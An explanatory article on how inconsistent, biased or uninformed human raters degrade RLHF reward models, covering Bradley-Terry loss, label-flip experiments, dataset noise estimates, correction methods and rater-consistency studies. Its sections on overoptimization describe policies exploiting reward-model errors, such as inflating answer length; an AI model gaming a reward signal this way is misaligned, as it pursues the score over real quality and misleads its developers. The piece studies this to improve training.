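# How inconsistent and unqualified raters degrade reward models, and what expert feedback vendors contribute

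## How human ratings become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful. Human raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model can then give any answer a numerical score, and further training adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. Raters see only a small share of the answers that the policy produces in training. The reward model scores the rest, so a fault in the raters' judgments spreads to answers that no person has seen.

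*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings. Some developers now grade answers against a rubric instead, a list of criteria with points attached, but a choice between two answers is still the simplest example of how a judgment becomes a reward.

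### From a choice to a policy update

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example from Anthropic's public preference data in which a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. One answer is "That's a tough one." The other is a paragraph of ordinary advice about splitting up the material, reviewing it regularly and resting. A rater reads both and picks one, and that choice is the preference label.

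The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. Call that number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the gap counts, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2.2 means about a 90% chance that a rater picks the higher-scored answer. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

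$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model already scores the advice at 1.2 and the shrug at −1.0, a gap of 2.2. If the rater picked the advice, the loss is about 0.1 and the scores barely move. If the rater picked the shrug, the loss is about 2.3, and the push on the gap is nine times as strong and in the opposite direction. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The pushes balance when nine in ten raters pick the advice, so a 90% majority settles at a gap of 2.2. In Anthropic's data, the label on this pair favours the shrug.

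InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. This takes much less work than judging each pair separately, but putting one answer in badly the wrong place can mislabel as many as eight pairs.

In the last stage the rater drops out. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise usually includes a penalty:

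$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have drifted from the starting model's.

### Why hard training finds the errors

That update makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they score high because they are good or because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers say that the policy "exploits" the reward model, but a search through enough answers will find the reward model's errors without any intent.

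In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the true score. As optimization continued, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the true score fitted $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and initial policies, $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs the later loss.

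Part of the shortfall is ordinary selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. An answer with proxy score $s$ then has an expected true score of

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

With as much noise as signal, half of the apparent gain is real, so more proxy reward still means more true reward. The true score falls only if something else goes wrong, and Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy's answers keep growing past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

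The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one, so its labels contained no errors. A policy can therefore exploit a reward model even when the raters are perfect, and rater error adds to the problem. Gao and colleagues mention rater error but leave it out of their experiment. One form of it is raters choosing answers that only appear to match what they want.

The pattern looks similar with real human labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a reward model for summaries became anti-correlated with human preferences once a policy had trained against it hard enough. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. The two models' scores showed similar progress by a policy for roughly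 150,000 training samples. After that, the model the policy was training against gave it higher scores than the other model did. Training a policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods.

The KL penalty is the usual brake. In Gao and colleagues' setup it worked much like stopping early and bought no better trade-off, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. How far a policy can safely move seems to depend on how many comparisons stand behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an achievable gain proportional to

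$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

roughly, for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, and the formula fits their experiments closely (again with a large reward model in the human's place). The useful budget thus grows only with the logarithm of the data: going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 extends it by no more than going from 1,000 to 10,000 did. The same form holds when the labels carry random Bradley-Terry noise, with a different constant. But the proof takes each label to be true quality plus independent chance, so it offers no reassurance about raters who all lean the same way.

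### Four faults in a label

A preference label can be wrong because of a random slip, such as when the rater clicks the wrong button or skims one of the answers. The label in favour of "That's a tough one" looks like a slip, though nobody can be sure from the record. Extra raters help because random slips don't consistently favour the same answer. If three raters each slip independently on 16% of pairs, their majority label is wrong on about 7%.

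Systematic bias leans one way, towards longer answers, say, or towards flattery. Ten raters with the same lean produce the same wrong majority as one, and the reward model learns the lean as if it were quality. Better instructions may reduce it, or a correction for the known lean. A larger head count won't. (Researchers use "label noise" for slips and biases alike, which is unfortunate given how differently they behave.)

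Missing knowledge is a separate problem, because a rater can follow every instruction carefully and still not know which answer is true. Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect much fact-checking from them, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The resulting reward models showed a similar weakness on a question about US presidential elections. They strongly favoured a fluent answer that put the Electoral College at 270 members (it has 538) over one that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the fluent answer by hand, so it was unlike the model-written answers in training, and the raters may be only partly to blame. People who cannot check facts tend to judge by polish and confidence, so missing knowledge often shows up as bias. But it needs a different fix, either a domain expert (someone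 with training or work experience in the field) or a reference to check answers against.

Some pairs also have no single right answer. Wang and colleagues give a mild case in which a user wants help with a running routine, and both answers ask nearly the same question about what kind. In a harder case, two competent physicians might disagree because one wants an answer to urge a hospital visit and the other thinks that would be needlessly alarming. Neither has made an error, but a majority vote discards their disagreement, and the Bradley-Terry model can't record it either. A pair that splits the raters evenly gets a gap near zero whether the answers are equally good, the raters clicked at random, or two groups were each certain that a different answer was better. Distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the labels, such as who the raters were or what reasons they gave.

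### What agreement measures

Since the right answer is usually unknown, researchers fall back on inter-rater agreement: how often different raters give the same judgment. Percent agreement is the plain version. Its weakness is that raters who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, for two raters choosing among categories, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

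If two raters agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Chance agreement is higher when most ratings fall in one category. Two raters who each mark 90% of answers as safe would agree on 82% by chance, so 80% agreement gives them a kappa of about −0.1.

For numerical scores, such as a rating from 1 to 7, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. If the answers account for a variance of 3 and everything else for 1, the correlation is 0.75. Some versions count a rater who is always one point stricter as disagreeing, and others don't. The correlation drops when the answers are all about equally good, even if the raters are careful, because the answers then contribute little variance.

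Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a near miss on a scale as less serious than a wide one. It can be much lower than the raw percentage of matching ratings. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), people coded how research papers describe their raters. The coders matched exactly 79.2% of the time, but alpha averaged only 0.585. In several categories nearly every paper got the same code, so the coders could match without much skill.

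Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are accurate, even after correcting for chance. Two raters who both believe the figure of 270 electors will agree perfectly, but both will be wrong. A developer can't detect this shared error by asking the same raters to evaluate the finished policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment with labels from Scale AI, calls that "perilous", because good ratings from those raters show only that the policy fits their habits.

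### What the early figures imply

Later work often cites two figures from 2022. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons, a rate Bai and colleagues called poor. Both figures are old, and each describes the people on one project, but later figures are not obviously better. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used four raters per item, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Average agreement was 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

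One can turn such a figure into a rough error rate. If two raters each err independently at rate $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For $A = 0.726$, this gives an error rate of about 16%, or one label in six. The 63% figure gives about 25%, but the formula fits that case badly because it assumes researchers and crowd workers are equally reliable. If the researchers never erred, crowd workers' errors would account for all of the disagreement, and their error rate would be 37%.

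The calculation assumes that every pair has one right answer, that both raters err at the same rate, that this rate is the same on easy and hard pairs, and that their errors are independent. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. If raters agree correctly on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the other 55%, where the two answers are equally good, agreement is again about 72.6%, even though nobody has made a mistake. If a shared misconception reverses what raters take to be the right answer on one pair in ten, and they otherwise slip at the 16% rate, agreement stays the same but the true error rate rises to about 23%. So 16% is best read as the rate of random slips that would produce the observed disagreement if there were no other cause.

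Ouyang and colleagues also report a result that should discourage grading raters by how often they agree. They chose their training raters with a screening test, partly for skill at spotting harmful answers. Members of a second group, hired through the same vendors without screening, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did. This doesn't show whether the unscreened group was better or worse, since its members may have had more uniform tastes or shared more mistakes.

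Deciding between explanations like these requires knowing who the raters were, and published papers often omit some of those details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main natural language processing conferences and journal. Papers reported how raters were recruited for 90.4% of tasks and how expert they were for 86.5%, but reported language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. The expertise figure may overstate disclosure, since the coding scheme has a separate value for tasks that need no special knowledge. The sample also favours papers that mention human rating in the title or abstract, so the true rates could be lower. Studies that used raters to evaluate a model's output disclosed less than studies that used them to build a dataset.

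## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Random slips are the easiest of the four faults to study because researchers can create them deliberately. They reverse a known share of preference labels at random, train a reward model as usual, and compare the result with training on the original labels. These experiments measure how much carelessness a reward model can tolerate. They show much less about the effects of bias or missing knowledge, because random flips don't imitate those faults.

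### What flips do to the reward gap

Suppose that a share $p$ of raters truly prefer the first of two answers, and that each label has a chance $f$ of ending up reversed. The first answer then appears to win with probability

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts true wins left unchanged, and the second counts true losses flipped into wins. With $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, $p'$ is 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% majority corresponds to a gap of 2.2 and a 74% majority to a gap of about 1.05, so flipping one label in five cuts the learned gap by more than half.

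The order of the two answers is sturdier. The formula rearranges to

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so flips shrink the winner's lead over even odds but don't erase it until $f$ reaches one half. With unlimited labels, a reward model could rank the answers correctly even at 49% flips.

When labels are limited, though, flips make it harder to establish which of two answers is better. For answers of similar quality, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-2f)^2$, where $f$ is the fraction of labels flipped. This is nearly three times as many labels at 20% flips, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%, so ten extra points of noise matter far more when the flip rate is already high. Flips also shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, so the reward model loses much of the difference between a weak answer and a terrible one. Without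 flips, a pair on which 99% of raters agree gets a gap of 4.6, and a pair on which 90% agree gets 2.2. At 20% flips, those gaps fall to about 1.35 and 1.05.

These results assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Errors concentrated on one kind of answer can reverse the reward model's ranking at a much lower error rate. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a short correct answer to a padded one, but 30% of those raters record the wrong choice, perhaps because they are swayed by length, while the other raters make no mistakes. The short answer then wins only 49% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the padded answer higher, even though only 21% of the labels on these pairs are wrong. If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset, they add about 2 percentage points to its overall error rate, a level at which random flips would do hardly any harm.

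### How much performance flips cost

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early systematic version of the experiment at Google Research. Their models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers are mostly of historical interest. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. A 770-million-parameter language model generated eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. To label the better answer in each pair, they used the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preference labels, treating those scores as the ground truth. They then added noise to the labels and trained the smaller model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model.

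They tried three kinds of noise:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise flips labels more often when the two answers have similar scores.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score and then prefers whichever answer comes out higher.

The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the large model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This is roughly what the $1/(1-2f)^2$ rule predicts. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above one half, but the win rate fell below one half at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

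All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion seems too broad, because the errors in all three were independent from pair to pair and favoured no particular kind of answer. The experiment therefore did not test errors like those of raters who are swayed by padding.

Strengthening the KL penalty didn't help, and neither did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Filtering worked better. The researchers kept only pairs that the large model scored clearly differently, and their best setting discarded more than half the data. This improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise, where errors cluster in close pairs, but not under random flips, which affect easy and hard pairs equally. The filter also relied on the large model's own scores, which served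 as the truth in this experiment and which a developer wouldn't have.

In July 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and separate reward models in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data and in a set of Reddit summaries. To test each reward model, they had a language model write 20 answers to a prompt, took the one with the highest reward, and asked GPT-5 whether that answer beat the language model's default answer. The table gives the win rates for the ordinary loss and for a corrected loss explained later.

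| Base model and data | Ordinary loss, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Corrected loss, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, helpfulness | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

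With the ordinary loss, the first 20 percentage points of flipped labels lower the win rate by 1.7 to 7.9 points, and the next 20 lower it by 7.3 to 12.9. The decline again steepens but is gentler than in the 2024 results. One likely reason is that the reward model here only picks the best of 20 answers, which exploits its errors much less than training a policy against it would.

Even the 0% column includes wrong labels, because the original data contains mistakes. If a share $e$ of the original labels is wrong, flipping a random share $f$ brings the total to $e + f - 2ef$. If we assume $e$ is 16%, the rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's raters, the three columns would have about 16%, 30% and 43% wrong labels.

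The 43.9% for Qwen is odd, because a reward model that had learned nothing would pick at random and should win about half the time, unless the default answer was better than a typical sample. The table also has no margins of error. One corrected model did slightly better after 20% flips than before (83.2% against 82.8%), so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

### Estimates for public datasets

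Noise in real datasets is much harder to measure. Papers often repeat a range of 20% to 40%, which comes from Gao and colleagues' table of published noise rates for crowd workers, reward models and AI judges. These rates measure disagreement with some reference judgment, which isn't always error.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues estimated the noise in individual datasets. Their estimates were 47.8% for SHP and 39.0% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, both human preference datasets. They estimated 6.1% for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and 3.6% for HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rate answers on several qualities. For the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, they estimated 1.4%.

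These figures come from Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding label errors. The usual procedure is to train a classifier on the dataset, have it predict the label of each example it wasn't trained on, and flag the labels that its predictions confidently contradict. This doesn't require anyone to read the answers, and Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flagged labels. A flagged label is therefore one that seems unlikely given the other labels, and it may or may not be wrong.

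The 39% estimate is doubtful because Pan and colleagues seem to have split each comparison into two single answers, labelling the winner good and the loser bad. They count 321,600 samples, almost exactly twice the roughly 161,000 comparisons in Anthropic's training data. If so, each label depends on a competing answer that the classifier isn't given, and a mediocre answer can be labelled good or a fine one bad because of what it was compared with. A classifier's predictions would contradict many such labels even if every rater had chosen correctly. The three datasets with low estimates include a score for each answer, so they don't have this problem.

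The flip experiments point the same way. If 39% of the helpfulness labels had been wrong from the start, reversing another 40% at random would have brought the total to about 48%, close to pure chance. Yet the Llama reward model trained on those labels still reached a win rate of 69.7%. (The experiment used only part of HH-RLHF, so the comparison is rough.)

HelpSteer's 3.6% estimate, by contrast, could be too low. If raters consistently mark padded answers as helpful, the classifier learns to predict those labels and may even flag the correct labels from the few raters who disagreed. A low estimate shows that labels are predictable, but shared mistakes can be predictable too. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low estimates to justify treating the labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as correct in their own experiments.

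### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, the algebra also runs backwards:

$$p = \frac{p' - f}{1 - 2f}$$

An observed 74% with 20% flips gives back the true 90%. The corrected loss in the table above builds this inversion into training. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the answer recorded as better minus the reward of the other one. The ordinary loss uses $\sigma(\Delta)$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the recorded winner. The corrected loss first works out how often that preference would show up in the labels after flipping, and compares this second probability with the data:

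$$L = -\log\big[(1-f)\,\sigma(\Delta) + f\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

(Wang and colleagues' version differs only by a constant.) The formula now accounts for the flips, so the scores no longer have to shrink to fit them.

In the earlier example, suppose the study advice scores 2.2 points above the shrug. With $f = 0.2$, the corrected loss reduces the push from a label that favours the shrug from 0.9 to about 0.21, because a surprising label is quite likely to be a flip. It reduces the push from a label that favours the advice from 0.1 to 0.07. If 74% of the recorded labels favour the advice, the total pushes in each direction balance at a gap of 2.2, which is the correct gap when 90% of the labels favoured the advice before any were flipped.

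With 40% of labels flipped, the correction raised win rates by 2.9 to 14.3 points. Win rates never returned to their level with no labels flipped, because the formula can restore the size of a gap but not the information lost to the flips.

In practice nobody knows the flip rate, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They prove that guessing too high does no harm, even when the rate varies between prompts, as long as the guess is at least as high as the rate for any prompt. But the proof assumes that one answer in every pair is definitely better. When raters genuinely disagree, a high guess erases that disagreement. For example, if they split 70 to 30 and no label is flipped, correcting for a 30% flip rate makes them appear unanimous.

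Shared ignorance is a worse problem for this correction than random slips. Suppose 80% of raters choose the fluent answer that gives the Electoral College 270 members. With $f = 0.2$, the correction counts the 20% who knew better as slips and yields an estimate that everyone prefers the false answer.

### Calibrating with a small clean set

An alternative is to obtain a few labels that are known to be right and use them to estimate where the others go wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, proposed such a method in October 2026. It works on single answers labelled good or bad, and the researchers leave comparisons between two answers to future work. The procedure has four steps:

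1. A small neural network reads each answer in the noisy data and estimates two error rates. The first, $\mu$, is the chance that raters record a good answer as bad. The second, $\nu$, is the chance that they record a bad answer as good.
2. The method uses these rates to undo the noise in each label. With a recorded label $r$ of 1 for good and 0 for bad, the recovered label is $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$. If $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a recorded "good" becomes 1.5 and a recorded "bad" becomes about −0.17. These values look strange, but they average out to 1 for truly good answers and 0 for truly bad ones.
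3. An optimal transport algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to match two collections, pairs the recovered examples with the clean ones. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the labels agree. Training adjusts the estimated error rates to lower the total cost, so that similar answers end up with similar labels.
4. The reward model then trains on a loss that uses the same rates. In the example, a label of "good" contributes 1.5 times the loss for "good" minus 0.5 times the loss for "bad". Averaged over the noise, this equals the loss that clean labels would have given, provided the estimated rates are right.

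With two separate rates for each answer instead of a single flip rate, the method can in principle detect and correct for raters who often mark padded answers as good but seldom make the opposite mistake. To do this, it needs a clean set with enough padded answers, labeled by people who don't share the habit. It also needs $\mu + \nu$ to stay below 1, so that a good answer is still more likely than a bad one to be labeled "good".

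Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data as clean and flipped labels in the rest, at rates that varied from answer to answer. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain. On HelpSteer, $R^2$ was 0.343 for CleanRM, 0.291 for the best competing method and −0.187 for ordinary training, which is worse than always guessing the average. With a single flip rate instead of individual ones, CleanRM's $R^2$ dropped to 0.100. CleanRM also had the highest $R^2$ on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, but other methods had lower mean absolute error on all three datasets. A policy trained with CleanRM's rewards scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.665 with an ordinary reward model.

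The "clean" labels in these experiments are the datasets' original ratings. If HelpSteer's raters shared a misconception, both the clean set and the test set contain it, and a reward model that reproduces it is scored as accurate. The same could happen in practice, where Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated labelling. Repeated labelling by the same kind of rater would leave the misconception in place. An expert audit might remove it, but then the missing knowledge comes from the experts, and the algorithm only applies it to the remaining labels.

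### Wrong answer keys

For mathematics and some programming tasks, developers can train models without raters. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored answer and gives a reward if they match. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a wrong stored answer is the equivalent of a flipped label.

Two studies from 2025 suggested that incorrect labels do little harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes how Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on incorrect answers and came within 5% of the accuracy that clean data gave on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also cites Lv and colleagues, who reported large gains even with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random.

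In March 2026 Zhu and Kang re-examined the data that Shao and colleagues had used. The supposedly wrong keys were answers by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had failed an automatic check. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the automatic check had failed to match equivalent expressions. They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, compared the "wrong" keys with those lists using software and a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. They found no errors in a final sample of 100, but 16.4% is well below the 40% found in the first sample, even allowing for that sample's small size.

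Training on the remaining answer keys, all of them wrong, lowered accuracy relative to clean data by 9.0% on MATH-500, and by 10.0% and 8.5% on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. The loss grew in proportion to the share of wrong keys, from about 1.5% with a tenth of them wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong, and there was no threshold below which wrong keys were harmless.

Part of the earlier finding still holds. The model trained on wrong answer keys did better than its untrained version when each had one attempt per problem. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format, so it had probably learned little mathematics. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained version when each had several attempts.

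Lv and colleagues' result may also be correct for the noise they used. If each attempt's reward is flipped independently at random, right answers still earn more on average as long as fewer than half the rewards flip. A wrong answer key rejects the right answer every time, a 100% flip rate on that problem, so more attempts don't help. These wrong keys were also the model's own typical mistakes, and during training it earned rewards 149% higher than on clean data, mostly for errors it was already inclined to make.

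Zhu and Kang tried five improved training algorithms with half the answer keys wrong. None consistently beat the basic algorithm, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below basic training on clean data. One of the five corrects rewards for a known error rate, much like the corrected loss above, but it didn't help even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. Its formula assumes that errors are independent of the question, whereas these errors depended entirely on the question.

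Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, which uses human-written queries as the answer key. One author proposed corrections and a second checked them, and they found errors in 372 examples, or 62%. They then trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones. Training on the corrected examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% higher accuracy on a test set whose own errors had already been fixed. The algorithm that corrects for a known error rate brought no consistent gain here either. These experiments all used tasks with answers that a program can check, and Zhu and Kang leave open whether open-ended tasks are as sensitive to errors.

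## Raters who contradict themselves

When two raters choose differently, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have slipped. Asking each rater the same question twice helps distinguish the two, because a settled taste should produce the same choice both times. The earlier estimate of a 16% slip rate for InstructGPT's raters assumed that slips caused all their disagreement. If each rater had repeated their own choices 90% of the time, the same formula would give a slip rate of about 5%, and most of the disagreement would have to come from lasting differences between the raters.

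Widely used preference datasets seldom contain such repeats. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead looked in two datasets for similar prompts that the same person had scored. They argue that many scores don't record a preference at all, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine scores from different people.

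### Similar prompts with different scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers chose many borderline prompts in order to study disagreement.

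Ghafouri and colleagues selected pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored. To measure similarity, they used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. The cutoff was 0.9 in PRISM. They lowered it to 0.7 in PluriHarms because its raters never saw the same prompt twice.

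A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences in a rater's scores, which they considered more than ordinary noise. This threshold is low because, if the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, however steady the raters are.

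| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rate per rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The 56.4% is hard to reconcile with the 19.9%. It seems to come from a larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, described in an appendix, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. PRISM raters scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt, and if the larger pool includes those answers, raters count as inconsistent just for preferring one answer to another.

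### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to sort responses into four kinds. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion and wanted to be cooperative. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out in the question.

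| Response | How it arises | Test | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | The rater has no view but must give a score | Repeat the item in a later session | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot | The rater judges by whatever stands out at the time | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and treat the score with caution |
| Artifact of the question | The rater misreads the task, or the order of the items sways the score | Change the order, and look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen the raters |
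| Stable preference | The rater holds a real view | Check that the score survives repetition and rewording | Train on it, and preserve differences between raters |

The researchers applied this scheme to 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had given the same answer from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as no real opinion. In one of these, a rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In one of these, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, and a rater could see that reply as balanced or as evasive. Four were artifacts, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question, which the same rater also scored as 1. The remaining case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

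The scores did little to separate these groups. All 44 cases had failed the same test, and the average gap was between 31 and 37 points in each of the three larger groups. The researchers sorted the cases mainly by content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Their finding that all 18 generic exchanges showed no real opinion therefore mostly restates the rule they used. They acknowledge that an absent opinion and a very unstable one can look identical. This is a problem because cases with no opinion should be excluded, while those with an unstable opinion need a better question.

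If a rater picks the same answer in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that weak preference as a gap of 1.1 between the two answers' scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for opinions that shift between legitimate considerations, but argue that the model can't distinguish such a rater from one who is swayed by wording. That seems right, and the rater swayed by wording does more harm because those errors all go in the same direction.

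Repeating items need not add much work. In the least demanding version, raters see 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which gives only a rough estimate of consistency. With 20 repeats, a rater who truly makes the same choice 80% of the time could easily score from 60% to 95%.

None of these tests detects raters who understand the question differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both can be consistent. Detecting these differences requires interviews or statistical checks on whether a question works the same way in different groups.

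### How alike the pairs are

Some of the flagged pairs clearly deserve different scores, even though their prompts are similar. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same answer. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers, usually to the same prompt, and one may have been better. Of the 65 pairs with the same answer, 44 also involved the same model, and these are the cases described above.

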